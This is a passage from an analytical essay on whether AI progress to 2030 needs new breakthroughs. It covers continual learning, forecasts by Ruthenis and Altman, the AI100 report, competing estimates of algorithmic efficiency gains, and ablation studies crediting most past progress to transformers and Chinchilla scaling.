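Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. If that is true, refining current models won't lead to continual learning of this kind.

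Cursor, a coding tool, already uses a crude form of continual learning. It collects data from many users and updates the weights of its autocomplete model in batches. Large batches limit forgetting, but Javed points out that every user then gets the same update, so nobody can teach a personal copy something specific.

Much depends on how far a long context can replace changes to the weights, as Amodei is counting on it to do. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, but he argues for changing the weights by citing people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. This is a good example of deep relearning, but most office jobs require much less, and a long set of notes might be enough for a model to learn a client's taste in video.

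Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to pursue these ideas and need to fund it. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and Sutton mentioned during the recording that he had talked to the hosts that day about investing.

### A builder of reasoning models looks elsewhere

Jerry Tworek doubts that only refinement remains, even though reinforcement learning supplied much of what pre-training had lacked. His doubts are notable because he helped build the current paradigm. He joined OpenAI in 2019 and, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), worked on its reasoning technology from the early project known as Q* to o1, its first released reasoning model.

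Jerry Tworek announced his departure from OpenAI on 5 January 2026, saying that he could no longer do the fundamental research he wanted to do there. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that his new company is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and on designs that scale better than transformers. The company also plans to automate its own research with AI agents, so Tworek, though a critic of current methods, is betting that today's models can help find their replacements. The announcement doesn't explain the new algorithms, so his move shows what an insider believes but is, for now, little evidence that he is right.

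### Can small steps lead to a new design?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, makes an argument that doesn't depend on identifying the gap. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He predicted that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and expected that approach to kill everyone within a year by default.

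In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that evolution produced human intelligence through small changes. Ruthenis answered that small steps lead to large changes only if every candidate is made from a common material and any two candidates are connected by a path on which everything in between also works. In evolution that material is the genome, and in neural network training it is the network's parameters. He thought technology had nothing similar, so inventors could not reach the aeroplane by improving carriages, or the transformer by improving the simplest neural networks.

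The transformer turned out to be a poor example. The commenter Thomas Kwa pointed out that several inventions led up to it, and that a graph of language models' prediction error over time shows at most a change of slope when it arrived. Another commenter noted that attention, its central idea, had improved machine translation three years earlier.

Ruthenis withdrew the claim that technology has no continuous paths, but kept the narrower claim that the technology that ends up best at a job usually doesn't descend from the one that was best before. Cars replaced horses, for example, but didn't come from efforts to improve horses. He likewise expects AGI to come from a line of research that is now out of favour.

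The critics could accept this and still dispute that performance would jump. One replied that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and that among Ruthenis's examples of cars, refrigerators and spacecraft, only rockets broke sharply with the trend. Ruthenis suggested that the record of the best available performance looks smooth because a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and people adopt it as soon as it becomes slightly better.

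This matters for forecasts to 2030 because a breakthrough can be necessary without being visible in the trend. The same critic sketched a future in which a new architecture appears in 2027, overtakes transformers in 2029 and then makes AI improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast. In that scenario, extending the current trend would give good forecasts until 2029, even though refinement alone would not be enough afterwards. Supporters of steady improvement argue against Ruthenis that small gains accumulate, which shows that refinement can achieve a lot but not that it can reach every design.

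### Altman's bet and the AI100 report

In March 2026 a clip circulated of Altman telling a room of students, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". He expected it to bring as large a gain as transformers did over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, and said he would use AI to help look for it. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* and Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* transcribe the remark in nearly the same words.

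Altman predicted that a breakthrough exists but did not say that AGI requires one. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, nevertheless took the prediction as an admission that scaling won't produce AGI, and contrasted it with Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, to know how to build AGI. In February Altman had told students at a Stanford hackathon that anyone then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Those students would graduate in about 2028, which leaves little time to find, scale and release a new architecture. Later in the year he said the data clearly supported continued scaling, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports. Altman has reasons to defend transformers because his company is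 built on them, although the promise of another huge gain also appeals to investors.

The AI100 report of November 2026 is more independent. Stanford University organises this study every five years, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the latest panel of 12 experts. The panel concluded that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on data and compute. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

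Most of this supports the other side as much as it supports the need for breakthroughs. Longer reasoning is already part of today's paradigm, developers routinely make smaller models by distillation, and "smarter algorithms" could mean one major idea or many minor ones. The panel did not predict a stall, either. Its list of findings, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, ends with the expectation that the next five years will be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

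The study's history is a reason to be cautious about predicting AI's limits. Its 2021 edition doubted that AI would develop common-sense reasoning, and language models proved it wrong, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news article on the new edition.

### How the predictions have held up

Ruthenis made unusually specific predictions, and by late 2026 several had gone badly.

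| Claim in March 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rival views of AI progress will lose their credibility by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Longer reasoning probably won't "solve" mathematics | In serious doubt |
| Reports of innovation by AI will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Software agents break down on complex code | Wrong where tests can check the work |
| Reinforcement learning won't generalise far beyond easily checked tasks | Partly right |
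| Language models will still be only tools in the 2030s | Too early to judge |

Results in mathematics weakened this case the most. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Ruthenis had mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2025. But he doubted that they would go on to solve mathematics as a whole, and wrote that if they did, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

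The remaining objections are reasonable, but they describe a much smaller gap than the one Ruthenis claimed in 2025, when he thought models did well only on problems close to their training data. One theorem, even this one, is limited evidence about mathematics as a whole. Defenders of his view can also say that a precisely stated problem with a checkable proof is the ideal case for current training, and that proving a conjecture is different from thinking of one worth proving. Alpöge's part in the work also matters, because Ruthenis complained that people supply the direction and then credit the model.

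Ruthenis also expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to bring only subtle improvements. That prediction is harder to judge because he meant models with about 100 and 10,000 times GPT-4's scale, and version numbers no longer correspond to such increases in compute. He had guessed that OpenAI might use the GPT-5 name for a combination of existing products. In software, at least, the improvements were not subtle. In early 2026, models did months of useful work on Greenblatt's projects with occasional nudges, and these were the kind of projects on which Ruthenis had said agents failed.

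Those projects also weaken Sutskever's example of the returning bug, because an agent that reruns its tests after each change will usually catch the bug. This removes much of the practical harm on tasks that have good tests, though it doesn't improve the model's judgement.

The claim about reinforcement learning has held up better. In the interview where he defended scaling, Altman also said language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that require good judgement. Zvi still called AI remarkably bad at writing in the same newsletter in which he celebrated the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year, the best systems scored 38.8% on PaperArena, a test of working with research papers, compared with 83.5% for experts with PhDs, and the best model on a clock-reading test was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may have closed both gaps. Simple failures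 like clock reading often disappear, so they are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

Sample efficiency and continual learning are the remaining gaps most likely to need a new idea. The successes of 2026 show how much developers can achieve without a model that can learn a job from a few weeks of its own experience. Ordinary benchmarks seldom measure this ability, because most start afresh with each question. Commenters on Ruthenis's essay suggested better tests, such as playing newly invented games against average people, finding and completing work on freelance websites, or earning a degree from an online university. The new games would allow the cleanest comparison, because a person and a model could both start with no experience and play the same number of practice rounds.

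## How efficiency gains are measured and why the estimates disagree

Amodei guesses that training efficiency improves 4× a year, and published estimates range from under 2× to about 60×. This difference greatly affects forecasts for 2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows 5× a year, or 625× over four years. If efficiency improves 3× a year, it improves 81× over the same period, and larger training runs contribute more to progress than efficiency does. If it improves 10× a year, the four-year gain is 10,000×, and better methods and data contribute more than larger runs.

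Researchers usually estimate efficiency gains indirectly, by taking the improvement in AI capability and subtracting the part that extra compute explains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. The AI estimate therefore includes the effect of everything else that changed, such as better data, as well as any mistakes in the compute figures.

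### Following the cheapest model at a fixed level

The simpler method fixes a level of capability and tracks how much compute it takes to reach it. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied it to models from 2023 to 2025:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. List the models that reached it, with their release dates and Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.
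3. Keep only the models that used less compute than any earlier one on the list.
4. Plot their compute against time on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. The slope is the yearly gain.
5. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

Scher estimated the yearly efficiency gain at twelve score levels. The median was 16×, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted was 57×. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2.1× to about 30,000×.

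Two Chinese models show how such large numbers can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and beat it on benchmarks. A tenfold fall in training compute over that time is equivalent to about a 40-fold fall per year.

Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can match something that already exists. It differs from how quickly the best models would improve if compute stayed fixed. Catch-up may well be faster, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs.

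### Fitting a formula to many models

The other method uses all the models at once. Researchers write down a formula that links capability to compute and date, then find the values that fit best. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law for prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and the other letters are constants. The study multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if each parameter and token became steadily more useful. The two growth rates together give the efficiency gain. The halving time of about eight months is equivalent to a gain of 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.8× to 6.3×), which is usually rounded to 3×. The "2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to be this same result, so it shouldn't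 count as separate evidence.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a single capability score C, which they built from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes, then worked out b for every other model. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year at the frontier, the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

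Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in k between families change the estimate a lot. The estimate is 4× a year using only Llama 2 and 20× a year using only Llama 3.1.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability with METR's time horizons. To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, they estimated how much extra compute lengthens the horizon within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their estimate of the gain in algorithmic efficiency was about 3.5× a year.

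In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) added the developer's identity to the formula and fitted it to 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that progress shared across the field raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of the periods they compared are about 19 months apart, so this comes to roughly 3.5× a year.

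### The estimates side by side

The comparison also includes two other estimates. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026), an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, trained small models from scratch with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Anson Ho, who led both Ho papers, gave a personal best guess in a February 2026 Epoch AI essay. The guess covers all training, including post-training, and Ho warned that it might change from one day to the next.

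| Estimate | Approach | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Formula, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3×; 1.5× to 64× with updated data |
| Scher (2025) | Fixed level, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× around Scher's own guess of 20× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Formula, many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Formula, time horizons | 3× to 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
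| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | Formula with developers | About 3.5× | Not given as a yearly rate |
| *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026) | Small-scale experiment | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Epoch AI essay (2026) | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

Ho thinks different approaches are unlikely to all point to rapid progress by coincidence. That is reasonable, but the approaches are less independent than they look, because several use Epoch AI's data and Ho led three of the seven.

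The experiment has the narrowest range because its researchers controlled the compute and repeated most of the runs. That range accounts for noise in the experiment but not for the larger uncertainty about whether results from small models apply to large ones.

### Why the cheapest model is a bad guide to the average

Mertens and colleagues' data yield three quite different estimates of efficiency gains, depending on the measure. Their formula puts shared progress at 7.5×. Over roughly the same period, the compute used for the smallest model to pass a fairly low score fell 50× among major developers, and about 8,000× when they included small developers. The formula attributes much of that fall to particular companies and models.

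Scher's higher figure doesn't directly contradict the estimates near 3×. The fixed-level method picks out the most efficient model at each score, and that model is often atypical. It may be distilled or specialized, or its compute estimate may be too low.

Leading developers seldom disclose their training compute, so errors in the compute estimates are a serious possibility. These errors don't average out, because the method always keeps the lowest figure. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× because a couple of entries were wrong, which Scher later corrected. Release dates can also distort the rates. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, a fivefold gain each month would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

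Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that Scher's result depended on a few models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. When Scher removed the two most likely cases, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers have increasingly trained models for the benchmarks and newer models reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. He also thought 3× was too low. Their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were fairly close, implying falls of about 20× (Scher) and 13× (Shah) at one capability level.

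Estimates also depend on the performance level chosen. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. These rates equal yearly efficiency gains of about 3× and 250,000×. Few models had reached 88%, so a couple of releases could determine the trend at that level.

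Nearly all the estimates leave out post-training compute, because developers publish so little about it. Researchers usually score the finished model but count only the compute for pre-training, which makes the model look more efficient than it is. Scher thinks the omitted compute is below 10% for most of the models in the analysis, though Grok 4 used far more.

### Developers of unequal skill

The 2024 formula assumes that every developer in a given year is equally skilled. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this assumption can distort the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also collect the most data, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of their skill to dataset size and underestimate progress over time. If skilled developers instead collect less data because they can stay ahead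 without it, the fit will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate progress.

The size of the error depends on β, the exponent that describes how much extra data helps. The estimated rate of progress in data efficiency is β_year/β, where β_year is the yearly improvement in the fit, so a β that is too small inflates the rate. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, but was about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit.

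If bias explained the whole difference, the estimated growth rate would be about nine times too high. The factor of nine applies to the exponent, so the same correction would reduce the full estimate from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

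Mertens and colleagues confirm that developers differ, estimating that Microsoft gets 60.5× as much out of its compute as small developers do, and DeepSeek 2.3×. After allowing for these differences, they still find shared progress of roughly 3.5× a year, so 1.1× looks too low for recent years. This doesn't fully answer Whitfill, though, because the formula gives each company one fixed level of skill. Even within a company, the most efficient models (at the 90th percentile) get 41× as much from compute as the least efficient (at the 10th).

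The DeepSeek figure is also surprising for a company known for cheap training. Microsoft's Phi models learned from textbook-style data, so some of what the formula measures as skill is probably good preparation for this kind of test.

### Training costs, running costs and distillation

Training efficiency is about the compute needed to produce a model, and inference efficiency is about the compute needed to use it. If a developer halves a model's parameters and doubles its training text, training compute stays the same, but generating each word of an answer takes about half as much compute. The two can also move in opposite directions. Qwen3-30B-A3B took much less compute to train than its predecessor but more to run on the same tests, because it wrote far longer answers.

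*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of fixed quality by a factor of about three each year. Byrnes warns in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this figure doesn't confirm the training estimates, because it measures something different. He thinks most of the fall in cost comes from distillation. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small ones, which then reach scores that used to require a large model.

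Distillation makes models cheaper to run, but it also makes training efficiency harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. Researchers normally count only the small model's own training run, which here gives an efficiency gain of more than 30×. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and the two runs together used 103% of BERT's training compute.

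Ho and colleagues (2025) left out distilled models for this reason. Scher kept them because developers do use existing models to train new ones. Including them makes sense for predicting how soon a smaller company could match today's best model, but it would be misleading for predicting how far the best model will advance. Outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled, so both approaches are imprecise.

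### Is it mostly better data?

"Algorithmic progress" may be a poor name for what these methods measure. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data has contributed more than algorithms. His main example is that Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's larger dataset included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge.

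Spending on training data supports the same conclusion. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply this data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers.

He presented this as a judgement from experience and suggested testing it by training an old and a new design on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* ran a similar test. It combined seven yearly model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with seven public text collections, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain over the period and better model recipes gave 3.7×.

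This is the best evidence for Millidge's view, but the gains from better data and better recipes must partly overlap. Multiplying the two gives 44×, while the joint rate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years.

Scale is the larger problem. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a typical frontier budget in early 2024, is a million times bigger than the largest run in the experiment. Small models have little capacity and benefit a lot from carefully chosen text, while large models may do better with more text of lower quality. Many design changes also help only in large runs, where they keep training stable or within memory limits. Both effects would make data look more important in a small experiment. On the other hand, the researchers didn't test synthetic or expert-written data, which is central to Millidge's argument.

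*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes's essay, describes a gain of more than 10× on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without distillation or synthetic data. That weakens the strongest version of the data argument, but better selection of ordinary text could still explain part of the gain.

Millidge's point also applies more to the later, benchmark-based estimates than to the 2024 study, which used tasks like predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. Practice questions help a model much more on a benchmark than on that kind of task, so targeted data may be one reason why the later estimates are higher. Even the 2024 study can't separate better data from better use of the same data, as it acknowledges.

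Ho now thinks data probably explains much of the measured gain, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so Ho isn't sure this explanation fits the estimates.

Millidge attributes most of the gain to engineering improvements. The need to prepare examples for so many separate tasks made him think that models still lack something essential about learning, and that human-level AI was somewhat further away. People who expect refinement to be enough could draw nearly the opposite conclusion from his account of the gains.

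### What a yearly multiplier leaves out

A 10× efficiency gain in a year could come from one large idea or from fifty improvements of about 4.7% each. The smooth curves in these studies don't show which, because the researchers assumed smooth growth. The 2024 formula makes efficiency grow at a constant rate, and Ho and colleagues say that it can't reliably measure progress over short periods or the effect of a particular innovation.

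The multiplier also doesn't measure how much of the gain depends on growing compute. In an extreme example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, capability eventually stops improving once compute stops growing, even if researchers keep finding better algorithms. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the usual estimate for 2012 to 2023 falls from 2.7× a year to about 1.1× if the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent innovations are removed.

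## How much of past progress came from a few large ideas

Statistics on finished models can't easily show whether progress came from a steady stream of inventions or a few large ones, but experiments can help. Researchers can take a modern training recipe, undo one invention, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this for some of the best-known inventions of 2012 to 2023. They wanted to know which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues' formula implies for those years.

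In small models, less than 100× of the progress could be accounted for. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits grew as developers used more compute: the transformer, and a correction to how they divided compute between a bigger network and more text.

### Undoing one invention at a time

Researchers call this kind of test an ablation. The team started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They then compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same loss, the prediction error on text outside the training data. They used a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the altered models could reach.

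| Modern choice | Older choice | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
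| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

None of these changes reaches 2×, and together they achieve less than their separate results suggest. The team built a "retro" transformer that reversed four parts of the recipe at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern version was only 1.33× as efficient as the retro one. From an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced, to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

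This weakens the argument that thirteen gains of 1.2× equal one gain of 10×. A company that tests each improvement by removing it from a finished recipe will probably overstate their combined effect. The nanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem because each record builds on the previous one, so its time reflects all the improvements together.

For inventions they didn't test, the team took estimates from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Multiplying all three together with 7.9 gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 to explain.

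### An advantage that grows with compute

The team next trained LSTMs and transformers at a dozen or more sizes each, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. An LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29× as much to reach a lower loss.

Both designs followed a power law. Here C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can go below, because text is partly unpredictable:

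LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage grows with its own compute, C, as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

The retro transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Several years of refinement had lowered the transformer's loss a little, but hadn't made it fall much faster as compute grew. Changing the optimizer hardly affected the exponent either. Of the changes the team tested in scaling runs, only the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent much.

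### A mistake that cost more in bigger runs

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that recommended spending most additional compute on larger networks rather than more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that networks scaled this way were trained on too little text. They recommended about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a balance researchers call Chinchilla scaling after the model the team trained that way.

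The two rules differ more as compute grows. Under Kaplan's rule, a network trained with 100 times as much compute should be about 29 times bigger and use 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, it should be 8 times bigger and use 12.5 times as much text.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for loss was true:

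loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

This formula has the same form as Ho and colleagues', with N for parameters and D for training tokens. The team entered the values Kaplan's rule recommends for a given budget, then calculated how much less compute the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the same loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules perform almost equally well. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Chinchilla rule is 3.7× as efficient, and at 10²⁴ FLOP the same formula gives about 18×.

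In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

Chinchilla scaling is an odd example of a large idea. It changed how developers divide compute between model size and training data, a choice they already had to make, so it resembles an engineering improvement. But its benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's does. Someone with a strict definition of a breakthrough could say that the team found only one, the transformer.

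### How the team divides the credit

The team calculated the gains for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for 2023 based on the long-run trend in notable models. The largest runs of that period used far more compute, so the two scale-dependent gains would have been larger for those runs.

- Replacing LSTMs with transformers gives 352×.
- Moving from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7×.
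- Everything else gives 2.6×, most of which is presumably the 2× that the team assumes for mixture-of-experts.

The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Because the gains multiply, the team uses logarithms to divide the credit, which amounts to counting doublings. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling together give 352 × 3.7, or about 1,302×, and

ln(1,302) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 ≈ 88%.

In other words, about 10 of nearly 12 doublings came from two changes. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of the total.

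In the first version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total at 6,930× and the scale-dependent share at close to 90%. The revision halved the total but barely changed the share, so the share looks more robust. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× is 6.5 times the revised total. Better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

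The constant 2× estimate for mixture-of-experts may be too low. Tian and colleagues estimated a larger gain that grows with scale. They tested this by training a model with 17.5 billion parameters and got the predicted gain of over 7×. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research group Forethought, cites an estimate of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the total to about 11,800× and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. But developers learned some of the better ways to scale mixture-of-experts after the study's period ended, so these figures fit later years better than 2023.

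### How one invention can look like many

Suppose a new method appears in 2018 and nobody improves it afterwards. It is 10× as efficient as the old method at the compute developers use in 2018, and this advantage doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. Developers increase their compute tenfold every two years.

| Year | Compute, relative to 2018 | Gain over the old method | Gain over the 2018 method |
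|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 2020 | 10 | 20× | 1× |
| 2022 | 100 | 40× | 1× |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 80× | 1× |

Correct measurements of efficiency growth can differ widely depending on which method they use as the reference. Compared with the old method, the efficiency of each year's models has grown by 41% a year since 2018, which may lead an analyst to conclude that researchers keep inventing things, but it has not grown at all compared with the 2018 method.

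Gundlach and colleagues get the same result with real designs. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year relative to an LSTM but nothing relative to a dense transformer, provided that the 2× advantage over dense transformers is constant. Today's best method is the more useful reference for a forecast to 2030, because growth relative to LSTMs could stay high for years without any improvement on the methods that developers now use.

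It is less clear how much this affected the 22,000× estimate. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Ho and colleagues had data on models of many sizes from each period, and argued that the formula should have found no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The commenter conceded that the results are very noisy because compute rises with release date in the data. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho accepts that such formulas tend to assume there is no scale dependence.

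### Rare breakthroughs made steady by compute

These results support a third position in the debate about refinement and breakthroughs: large ideas are rare, but growing compute spreads the benefit of each one over many years, so progress looks smooth. If this is right, progress could continue to 2030 without another breakthrough, mainly because developers would still be getting more out of old ones. That progress would depend heavily on growth in compute, which Gundlach and colleagues warn could be limited by shortages of energy or chips, or by new regulation.

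Small developers gained much less from algorithmic progress over the same period than large ones did. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates that algorithms may have improved by only about 20× in a decade, less than the 32× gain from cheaper hardware expected under Moore's law. At the largest scales, algorithms improved by thousands of times or more.

Compute may also make new ideas easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. With 2026's compute, even a badly built transformer might be 100× as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one would be 1,000× as efficient, so researchers could hardly miss the idea. If so, breakthroughs are partly a result of scaling, and forecasters should worry less about luck. But ideas that become visible at 2030's scale might be more or less valuable than those of 2017, so the past rate is a weak guide.

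*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a rival explanation: researchers found ideas that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If compute had stayed flat, they would have had no reason to look for such ideas and no way to test them. They might have learned to use small runs much better instead. This explanation matters for whether AI-run research could speed up without more chips.

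The nanoGPT speedrun is a rough test of that explanation, because contestants work with a small model of fixed size. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that none of the record-setting innovations was clearly and strongly scale-dependent, and that the gains were slightly larger in small models. Contestants seem to have found the kind of improvement that the contest rewards, as the rival explanation would predict.

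Gundlach also gets a rate of 1.6× a year from the speedrun, much lower than the 4.7× a year that its first two years suggest. The contest began with a model much like GPT-2, so he spreads the total gain of roughly 30× over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared. That seems fairer, since contestants could use ideas others had published since 2019.

It is also close to the 1.58× a year that he derives from the first version of his team's study for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The two sources match less well over the years they both cover, 2019 to 2023, when the team's experiments account for a gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach thinks the study probably missed some innovations, though tricks that work only on the contest's model could explain part of the difference.

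### Where the experiments are weakest

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the main conclusion applies to 10²² FLOP. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, and notes that the scale dependence might itself change with scale. The team had little compute, and its final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result over such a wide range of compute. The total gain would be 485× if the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860× if it were 25% larger, even with the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value. Although the 3,360× estimate is therefore uncertain, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the gain in both cases, so it is reasonable to believe that these two changes dominated.

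Exponents also depend on the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154 for transformers trained on different data with a different tokenizer, compared with 0.093 here. That difference is more than twice the gap between the LSTM and the transformer. Comparing the LSTM with the transformer is still fair because both were trained on the same text, but the gap might be wider or narrower with different text.

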